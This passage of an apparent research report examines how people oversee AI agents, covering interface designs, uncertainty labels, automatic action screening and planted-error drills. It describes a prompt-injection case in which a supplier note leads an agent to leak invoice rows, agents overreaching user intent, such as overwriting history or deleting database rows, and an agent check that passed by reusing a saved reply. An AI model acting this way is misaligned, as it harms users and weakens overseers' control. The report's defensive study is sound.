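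Other experiments suggest that motivation can matter when it is more closely tied to the search. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same, though a target's frequency still had a stronger effect than its reward. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people who found the task motivating in itself were less affected by rarity. In "Click or Skip", a small bonus for each check led to many more checks.

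### Do sceptics make better overseers?

A week before the emissions task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more negative attitudes made more corrections, including more needless ones, but they missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. The link between attitude and accuracy remained after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. But the researchers didn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed from enthusiasts in some other way that made them better at the task.

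The task also favoured sceptics, because four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly corrects 25% of right suggestions, while an enthusiast catches 60% and wrongly corrects 20%. These figures are made up but match the pattern in the experiment. When 57% of suggestions are wrong, the sceptic judges 72% of them correctly and the enthusiast 69%. When only 5% are wrong, the sceptic judges 75% correctly and the enthusiast 79%. The enthusiast does better whenever fewer than a third of suggestions are wrong, unless missed errors do more harm than needless corrections. If a company picked sceptics to oversee a very reliable agent, the main result might be that more correct actions get blocked.

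Experience may have similar effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, people with more professional experience relied less on the AI, which protected them from its errors but could also lead them to ignore good advice. An inclination to think hard may be more clearly helpful, since Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people with less of it were more likely to rely on AI too much.

### Which influences always reduce checking?

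In these experiments, only the burden of the work consistently led people to scrutinize the AI less. They reported fewer errors when each report took extra work, and they relied more on the AI when they were short of time. People also usually check less when errors are rare, because long stretches without errors make checking seem pointless and make their searches careless. But people who happen to see a rare error early, or have just read about one, may check too much.

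Early experience, salience and attitude can each make people check an agent more or less. People check more after a bad start or an embarrassing mistake, or if they dislike AI, and less after a good start or a polished summary, or if they are enthusiastic about AI. None of these reliably indicates how much harm the next output could do.

Most of these influences lead the overseer of a very reliable agent to gradually check less, because the agent starts well, its errors are rare and most of its work looks fine. Much of that decline may be justified, but it is likely to affect all of the agent's work, including the few actions that could do serious damage. If the agent then makes one conspicuous mistake, the overseer may suddenly start checking everything, including work that has never gone wrong and would be easy to repair if it did.

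## Which displays help people find an agent's errors?

An agent's interface can direct people's attention to work that is worth checking, or it can make all of the work look fine. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The table gives examples of what an interface could show for this task. Most are made up, but the agent did make the assumption listed.

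| What the interface shows | Example |
|---|---|
| Actions | Every page the agent opened, with screenshots |
| A summary | "Looked up both prices, then compared them over four visits" |
| Assumptions | The family doesn't live in Washington State |
| Sources | A link to the aquarium's price list |
| Uncertainty | "70% confident", or a mark beside the child's ticket price |
| Consequences of an action awaiting approval | "This will charge four annual passes to your card" |

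A display helps with oversight if it directs people's checking towards the agent's errors. Suppose an agent gets 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong, and its interface marks 30 of the wrong outputs and 95 of the right ones. An overseer who checks only the 125 marked outputs will look at 30 of the 50 errors, compared with about six if they checked 125 outputs at random. If the marks were equally common on right and wrong outputs, they would be no better than random selection. Raising trust doesn't in itself improve oversight, because people who trust an agent more may check fewer of its outputs, whether right or wrong.

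### Explanations and forced reflection

Before LLM agents were common, researchers hoped that people would notice an AI's mistakes if it explained its advice. In early experiments the explanations mostly didn't help, so some researchers tried making people think before they saw the advice.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

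When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice picked the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people the design pushed to think. Pushing people to think also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time, so wrong advice still made both groups less accurate.

Across all questions, the two groups chose the right ingredient about equally often (56% and 57%). These averages imply that when the AI was right, forced reflection cut correct choices from roughly 72% to 67%. At those rates, forced reflection increases total correct choices only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. It could still be worthwhile with a more reliable AI if following bad advice did much more harm than rejecting good advice.

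Participants who trusted the AI more, or liked the design more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose between these designs by asking users which they trusted could easily pick the one with which users missed more errors.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggested that explanations had often failed to reduce overreliance because checking them took as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the correct exit from a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall when the exit was wrong.

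The highlighted route made no clear difference to how many wrong answers people accepted in small and medium mazes, but people who saw it in the largest mazes accepted fewer. Following a coloured line to see whether it crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a large maze. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to check and helped less. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid more for correct ones.

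These people seem to have weighed the effort of a check against its benefit, as the cost rule recommends. A good explanation reduced κ, the average time needed to find an error. But every wrong route in the mazes contained a visible mistake, which is often not true of an agent's work. An LLM can give a wrong answer and a fluent explanation that has no obvious flaw.

Later work suggests that more explanation isn't enough. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* cites an experiment by Gaole He and others in which seeing each step of an LLM's work made people more critical, but also increased their mental load and didn't improve their results.

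### Reading the record of an agent's actions

The fullest explanation of an agent's work is a record of everything it did. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent browses the web. The interface listed each action and kept screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once, because people who delegate work usually want to do something else while it runs.

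Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium question ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price, so it guessed, and only three participants noticed. Many participants found the record repetitive and hard to return to after a break. The record could also be wrong, as when one person read that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the basket contained only two.

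At least one participant left a detail unchecked on purpose, after noticing that the agent had found five of six tuna recipes and deciding that five were enough. That may have been sensible, judged by whether more checking was worth the effort.

The second study, also with 12 people, compared three shorter displays of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what a correct answer required followed by the assumptions the agent had made. The full record remained available with each.

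| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 min |
| Summary with links | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 min |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 min |

People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had followed a sensible process. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". A flowchart encourages this mistake, because a box labelled "read the reviews" looks the same whether the agent understood the reviews or not. The checklist directs attention to whether the answer meets the request, and the assumptions show choices the user might have made differently.

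The checklist looks best in the table, but each display came with different questions, so the checklist's may have been easier to judge. Participants also took over two minutes longer per answer with the checklist, and some felt lost without the sequence of steps and went back to the full record.

### Faster searches, but no more errors caught

For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record, so that clicking a requirement or assumption led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this design and four with the plain record. Half of the answers were wrong.

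| Measure | Plain record | New design | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Average confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual results vary), with a small correction for sample size. People caught errors 41 seconds faster with the new design, and their times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. Dividing 41 by 62 gives 0.66, and the correction lowers this to 0.65. The minus sign means people were faster with the new design.

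By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the times follow a bell curve, a g of −0.65 means that a randomly chosen search with the new design has about a 68% chance of being faster than one with the plain record, compared with 50% if the design had no effect.

With so few people, all these effects are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true effect could be large or zero. The interval for confidence after a missed error runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero.

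The averages for each kind of answer imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but wrongly rejected two right answers with the plain record and none with the new design. The small gain in accuracy came from avoiding those two wrong rejections.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the plain record, people's confidence averaged 5.05 when they accepted a right answer and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one, so low confidence was a sign that an answer needed another look. With the new design, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An overseer who feels sure of a wrong answer is less likely to ask a colleague or test the result later.

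The researchers suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed. They prepared the lists by hand and ticked a requirement whenever the agent's record listed it as met, even if the record was wrong. A reader could easily take such a tick for an independent check. A list that separated what the agent reported doing from what somebody had confirmed might avoid the problem, though the researchers didn't test one.

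Many participants also did the tasks themselves in a browser, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. In everyday use, people would probably rely more on the interface. On this evidence, the new design made some checks quicker but didn't help people find errors they would otherwise have missed.

Other designs also let users move from an overview to the details. *MUSE* (2026) describes one for data analysis, in which broad activities expand into actions and then into individual operations. In a test with eight people, *AgentGUI* (2026) cut the average time needed to answer a question about an agent's record from 145 to 90 seconds. But those participants knew which fact to look for, while an overseer searching for an unknown error also has to work out what to ask.

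### Uncertainty about an answer, a step or a word

An interface can also show where a model's output is most uncertain. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested three levels of detail in showing uncertainty with 192 people, who each answered eight difficult medical questions. They saw prepared LLM answers, half of them wrong, and could open links or search the web. One group saw an uncertainty score for each answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, a third saw uncertain words shaded in red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

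| Uncertainty shown for | Did people check wrong answers more than right ones? | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No clear difference | 66% |
| The whole answer | Yes, by their own reports (51% against 40%) | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | Yes, in recorded web searches (34% against 16%) | 65% |
| Each word | No clear difference | 65% |

Shading individual words made people agree with the LLM more often, both when it was right (89%, up from 83%) and when it was wrong (57%, up from 52%). Some participants found the shading a useful guide, while others called it visual noise. Of the three displays, the shading was the most detailed but the least useful for directing people's checks.

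Scores for each reasoning step worked better. People who saw them searched the web to check 25% of answers, compared with 34% for people who were shown no uncertainty information. But they still checked 34% of the wrong answers, so most of the searches they skipped seem to have been for right answers, which is the effect a useful display should have.

Whether the change made them better off is less clear. They didn't finish significantly faster, and their final answers were no more accurate. They also opened fewer of the links provided, and some said the AI had already given them everything they needed. A display that replaces an outside check with the model's self-assessment works only as well as that assessment, which is often too confident when an LLM is wrong.

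Better-directed checks didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because the questions were so hard. One participant described careful web searches and felt very confident, but got only half of the answers right. For this person, finding the right page wasn't enough to recognise the error. A display can help people choose where to look, but they may still lack the knowledge to judge what they find.

### Confidence labels and sources

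*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler labels in a much larger experiment. Each of the 5,151 participants saw one chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine, in which the answer was either right or wrong. Some versions included a confidence label, a percentage, sources, or sources with cautious or confident wording, and others had no indicator.

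The wrong answers contained substantial mistakes. The mathematics one, for example, multiplied a force by a mass instead of dividing. Yet people rated wrong answers 3.63 on average on a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, only slightly below the 3.78 for right ones. Among people who saw some indication of confidence, high confidence raised the average from 3.62 to 3.77, so the label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

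The researchers paired high and low confidence labels with both right and wrong answers, so the labels didn't indicate which answers were right. Trust differed slightly between the indicators, but the differences disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment shows that people give such labels a little weight, but not whether accurate labels would help them find errors. The researchers measured impressions and didn't record whether anybody checked an answer.

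Warren and colleagues interviewed eight other people, who interpreted confidence in conflicting ways. Some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate. Although the label was meant to guide checking, one person thought high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

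In one earlier study the paper describes, highlighting uncertain passages made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones, much as forced reflection had. In another, by Kim and colleagues, people were more confident in their own answers when the AI provided sources, and those who checked the sources were better at telling when they could rely on the AI. But people often don't open links, and an unopened link may still raise trust by making an answer look well supported. People seem to use evidence more when it is next to the claim and they can expand it with one click.

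### Approval requests that state consequences

A permission prompt usually shows only the next action, though the reason to refuse may lie several steps back. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains the full rows.

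The proposed prompt shows the user's original restriction and the fact that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, with links to the recorded steps that support this. The user then decides whether the action is acceptable. A program determines where the attachment came from by tracking which files the agent used to make which others, without relying on the agent's own description.

The researchers tested this on 80 volunteers. Each used one of four interfaces to judge 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe. The full log and the consequence statement contained the same facts, so comparing them shows the effect of organising the evidence.

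| Interface | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log and the user's restriction | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence statement with linked evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The consequence statement cut unsafe approvals by about 31 percentage points compared with the ordinary prompt, but safe approvals by only about 6, so it did more than make people generally suspicious. Most of that improvement came from giving people the missing facts. Compared with the full log, the statement reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so this gain may not be real. The evidence that the statement saved time compared with the log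 is somewhat stronger.

For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions whether they saw the log or the consequence statement. A single sentence may leave out too much of such a chain. Participants saw only correct statements, but in a separate test without people, the tracking program detected 107 of 120 violations. Real users would therefore sometimes see an incomplete statement, and nobody yet knows how often they would notice.

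Half of the proposed actions in this experiment were unsafe. If only one in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved the same way, replacing ordinary prompts with consequence statements would require about 15 extra hours of reading and cause about 190 extra false blocks for each additional unsafe action stopped. Using consequence statements could be worthwhile before an agent sends confidential files or deletes a database, but not before every small edit.

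### Finding choices the user never saw

Agents also make important choices without asking the user. For example, an agent might drop incomplete records from an analysis and report only the final result. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring programs that search an agent's work for such choices and show each one to the user with the evidence behind it. These programs would automate part of what Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did by hand when they listed an agent's assumptions.

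The researchers tested eight AI models as monitors. One test used 100 real coding sessions in which the user eventually objected to something the agent had done. The monitor saw the record up to that point and had to identify the choice that needed the user's attention. Grouping related requests, actions and replies helped all eight models find relevant evidence. The best two found at least one correct piece of evidence in 61% of sessions, up from 55% with the raw record.

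In another test, which resembled the search for silent defects, the researchers changed five documented behaviours in each of 100 programs without making the programs' existing tests fail. One change made a program accept answers similar to the correct one, although its documentation required an exact match. All eight models located the altered code more accurately when the evidence was organised.

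Sun and colleagues also added their method to Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the agent's check of an online service had passed because it reused a saved reply instead of contacting the service. In another, data meant for evaluating a model had leaked into its training, so the model's improved score was misleading. Codex disclosed these problems only with the added reviews.

These cases show that a monitor can bring a hidden choice to a user's attention, but they aren't a controlled test of whether people catch more errors with one. Such a test would give overseers the same work with and without the monitor's findings and compare their catch rates, false blocks and time. It would also need to include errors the monitor misses, because overseers might stop looking beyond its findings. A monitor that found six in ten important choices could then leave them worse at catching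 the other four.

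## Can fewer checks, automatic screening or planted errors do better?

A better display still leaves the overseer with the same number of things to look at. Other remedies use software to select what a person needs to see, or keep people alert by testing them with planted errors.

### How auto mode decides what to block

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with automatic screening. It doesn't screen file reads and searches, which change nothing, or edits inside the project folder, which developers can usually review and undo. The user's own permission rules still apply, except for very broad ones, such as a rule that allows any Python program.

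A classifier, which is a language model that allows or blocks each action, judges the rest. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't sway the decision. A quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders only what the first one flagged. In March 2026, Anthropic published these results:

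| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If 10 of 10,000 actions were harmful, the first stage alone would catch about nine of them but also block about 850 harmless ones. Both stages together would catch about eight and block about 40 harmless ones.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually asks the user or looks for a safer way to continue, so a false block often takes none of the user's time. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to permission prompts.

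### How much does the screener miss?

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. About nine were missed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's history. In an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, auto mode missed a larger share of overreaching actions.

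In Anthropic's tester study, the screener blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 143. The screener's block rate stayed flat as sessions got longer. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the screener blocked in this study.

Asking the testers as well would have added little. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the screener allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. At their usual rate, the testers would have refused about 16, so the commands that got past the screener seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

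Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026, before auto mode became the default. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and Anthropic's safety system had already flagged them. A language model graded them for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

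Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or doing safer work. The percentages also depend on what share of sessions the safety system flagged in each mode. Anthropic doesn't give those shares, but if the system flagged, say, 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which would reverse the result.

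Auto mode catches most overreaching actions, so it is an improvement for users who had switched prompts off. Anthropic acknowledges that it may give less protection than carefully reading every prompt, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Do people grow complacent about the screener?

Anthropic's results don't show whether people pay less attention once an automatic screener is in place. Some complacency seems likely, since people in flight simulations monitored steady, reliable automation poorly. But for commands like those in the tester study, complacency could hardly cancel out the benefit, because the screener would catch far more of them than the testers did even if users stopped looking altogether.

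Complacency could do more harm in work that the classifier doesn't check. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder, and the classifier screens for dangerous actions, not faulty code, so it would not stop an agent from writing a billing function that ignores refunds. A user who treats auto mode as a general safety check might review finished code less carefully and miss such a defect.

On the other hand, users who no longer answer dozens of prompts have more time to review the result. Screening could also make the remaining prompts more worth reading. In the example with 10 harmful actions in 10,000, both stages together block about 48 actions, of which 8 are harmful. If a person saw only those 48, one in six would be harmful instead of one in 1,000, and reading them at 30 seconds each would take 24 minutes, compared with 83 hours for all 10,000. Auto mode returns most blocked actions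 to the agent, so its users get only part of this benefit.

To find out which effect is larger, researchers could randomly assign developers to auto mode or permission prompts, plant silent defects in the finished code, and compare how many each group catches.

### Reviewing what the agent is least sure of

An overseer who can't review everything could start with the outputs most likely to be wrong, but this doesn't show how many errors get through in the rest. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, propose a rule that limits the share of errors that escape review.

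The agent or a separate program gives each output a confidence score between 0 and 1. The overseer checks every output that scores below a threshold and a small random sample of the rest. The table shows how this might work for 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, if the overseer spot-checks 5% of the high-scoring outputs and recognises every error they look at.

| Confidence score | Outputs | Errors | Checks | Errors that escape, on average |
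|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 200 | 45 | 200 | 0 |
| Above the threshold | 800 | 5 | 40 | 4.75 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 240 | 4.75 |

About 9.5% of the errors escape. An overseer who picked outputs entirely at random would need 905 checks to do as well.

The 40 spot checks catch almost no errors in this example, but they protect the overseer if the scores stop predicting errors well. Suppose an update makes the agent commit 20 more errors per 1,000 outputs, all with high confidence scores. An overseer who checked only low-scoring outputs would still find 45 errors and notice no change, even though the share of errors missed would have risen to 36%. With the spot checks, the overseer would have a 72% chance of finding at least one of the 25 high-confidence errors in the first 1,000 outputs, and a 98% chance of finding at least one such error within 3,000.

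The rule then uses these discoveries to adjust the threshold. When a check finds an error, the threshold changes by

η × (1 − p − α) / p,

where p is the probability that the rule would select that output for a check, α (alpha) is the share of errors that the overseer will allow to escape, and η (eta) sets how fast the threshold moves. With α at 10% and η at 0.01, an error that turns up in a 5% spot check raises the threshold by 0.17, while an error below the threshold lowers it by only 0.001. The spot check has such a large effect because each error it finds stands for about 20 high-confidence errors, 19 of which escaped.

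Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape will, on average, be close to α, however poor the confidence scores are. The gap is at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where γ (gamma) is the spot-check rate and n is the expected number of errors. With the settings above, this limit is 120/n, so guaranteeing a gap of at most five percentage points takes 2,400 expected errors. That means 48,000 outputs for an agent that errs 5% of the time, and 480,000 for one that errs 0.5% of the time. This is a worst case, and the gap may narrow much sooner.

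Another version of the rule limits undetected errors as a share of all outputs. Its guarantee is more reliable when errors are rare, and it fits the cost standard better because the harm depends on how many errors get through, rather than on the fraction of the agent's errors that do.

The researchers tested the method on existing data, including 7,040 chatbot replies, about 30% of which human reviewers had judged unsafe. A language model rated each reply eight times, and the share of "safe" ratings served as its confidence score. The share of unsafe replies that got through stayed close to the target. In a smaller set, which included replies disguised to fool automatic judges, two of the three methods tested let through slightly more unsafe replies than they should have.

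These tests used recorded judgements in place of a live reviewer, and the theory assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the overseer in the example recognised only 60% of the errors they looked at, 46% of all errors would go undetected instead of 9.5%. But selective auditing might help the overseer recognise more of the errors they look at, because people miss fewer errors when errors are common. About 19% of the outputs the overseer checks contain an error, compared with 5% of all outputs.

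A reviewer can also choose which parts of a single output to check. When Lijo's AI reviewer made only one lookup, it found the incorrect figure 32% of the time, about twice as often as a random lookup would have.

Random checks are better at revealing common problems than rare ones. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, calculate that 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if 25% of the work would fail an audit, but that 90 are needed if only 5% would. The same calculation gives 919 audits for a failure rate of 0.5%. Random checks can therefore show an overseer that an agent has become much worse, but they are a poor defence against a rare disaster.

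### False bombs in real luggage

Airports have long used planted errors to keep screeners alert. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, bomb or knife to the scan of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button on seeing a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback, and the system measures how many planted threats they catch. Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few need extra training.

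Some evidence that this kind of practice improves detection comes from sonar, where operators watch for faint, rare signals. In *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding*, Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994) ran four experiments in which they added artificial signals and told people how well they were doing. People detected targets much faster, and the benefit generally grew the longer they had been on watch. They also looked at the display more and raised somewhat more false alarms, though they quickly recognised most of these as false. A fifth experiment with trained operators confirmed the benefits.

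More recent airport research has examined how well the scores measure a screener's ability. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. Those who scored one standard deviation above average on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding it, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

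The scores help identify better screeners, but screeners caught planted items more often than real ones. The study had no comparison group without plants, so it can't show that they improved detection. Screeners caught a growing share of plants over the four years, perhaps because they became more skilled or had seen the same images before. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, which left screeners plenty of time to become familiar with the rest.

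### Can people learn to spot the plants?

If planted images look artificial, people may learn to search for signs of a plant instead of signs of a threat. Their scores would then rise even if they became no better at finding real bombs. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 planted images and judged 34% to contain a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65% for threats planted among loose items in a tray and 8% for those planted inside a bag.

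These flaws seem to have a small effect on scores. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested 83 other screeners on the same images. Screeners found a planted item more easily when it lay at an odd angle to the things around it. The researchers estimate that without such images, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. Items that seemed to pass through solid objects were not clearly easier to find.

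That estimate covers how flaws affect the detection of plants, but not whether looking for flaws has made screeners worse at finding real threats. Buser and colleagues also mention the risk that a screener may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system reports that a suspicious item isn't a plant. They recommend also keeping covert tests with real items, partly because these remind screeners that a suspicious item that isn't a plant may be a real threat.

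### Planting errors in an agent's work

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose a similar test for people who use AI advice in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. An organisation secretly adds a mistake to the AI's output and sees whether the user rejects it. The researchers compare this to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. A manager can write the mistake by hand or instruct the AI to give a convincing wrong answer, for example about which heart condition causes a particular sound. People who miss the mistake get a warning, and those who keep missing mistakes get training.

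The proposal includes no trial. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a similar suggestion, that firms occasionally insert errors into AI outputs and share the anonymous results with staff. The closest evidence from AI work is in *Looks Fine to Me*, where programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing their first results, though practice or suspicion may explain the gain.

Missing one planted error doesn't prove that someone relies on AI too much. Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following AI advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone. Someone who accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake without it, in which case they need medical training more than a warning about trusting AI.

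Airport data also suggest that a fair individual score requires many plants. Buser and colleagues found that each screener had to see about 100 plants before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Screeners had to see more when most of them caught nearly all of the plants. An overseer who reviews 20 outputs a day, 3% of them with plants, would take about eight months to see 100. A company could measure a whole team's performance much sooner.

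An error planted in finished work can do damage if the reviewer misses it, so someone must record each planted error and remove it before anyone uses the work. Hunter and colleagues would let doctors suspend drills in an emergency and run drills for nuclear command only in a separate training environment. They also warn that drills may make staff anxious or too distrustful of AI.

Planted errors can cause over-monitoring even when they work as intended. In the earlier example based on Lijo's formula, an agent that errs 0.5% of the time should run unchecked, at an average loss of 3 minutes per output. If a company adds enough plants to raise the apparent error rate to 3%, an overseer who responds sensibly to that rate will check each output for 6.3 minutes. The overseer will catch more real errors, but the total loss will rise to about 7.2 minutes per output, even without counting the time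 spent on plants. Plants are easier to justify where real errors are rare but very harmful, as at airports.

Errors planted to test an automatic screener don't have this drawback, because they don't take up the overseer's attention. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones auto mode would miss. Anthropic used the results to improve the screener, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo withheld some of the attacks from Anthropic, and the screener improved on those too, so the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had seen.

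### Does accountability make people check more?

People may check more carefully if they know they will have to answer for mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Kathleen Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found less of this bias when people had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

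Holding people accountable only for errors can also lead to too much checking, as it may have for the engineer who felt obliged to read AI's work line by line. A developer whose manager counts only completed changes has an incentive not to read them at all. Someone accountable for both errors and time has an incentive closer to the cost standard. But accountability doesn't give people information they lack, so it wouldn't help a user whose permission prompt shows only "python3 setup.py".

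Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to hold their staff accountable for understanding the work AI does for them. In their proposed audits, an independent expert picks a piece of research or software and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If nobody can explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it until somebody can. They say the result shouldn't affect anyone's performance review. Such an audit could reveal that a team no longer understands its own code, but no trial has shown whether it would help people catch more errors.

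### Matching the remedy to the cause

People miss errors for different reasons, and a remedy for one cause may do little for another.

| Why people miss errors | Remedies that address it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue from too many checks | Automatic screening, selective auditing | Errors that the software misses may never reach a person |
| Errors are rare | Planted errors, reviewing only flagged items | Plants can lead people to check more than the real errors justify |
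| Misplaced trust | Random checks, planted errors with feedback, accountability | Random checks seldom find rare errors |
| Lack of skill or knowledge | Training, automatic screening | Training takes time, and the screener may miss the same errors as people |

A company could look for the main reason its overseers miss errors by planting obvious and subtle ones at random times of day. If overseers catch the obvious errors in the morning but miss them in the afternoon, they are probably tired, and fewer checks should help. If they miss obvious errors all day, they may trust the agent too much or have stopped expecting errors, and feedback on what they missed might help. If they reliably catch the obvious errors but not the subtle ones, they are paying attention but need better evidence or more knowledge of the subject.
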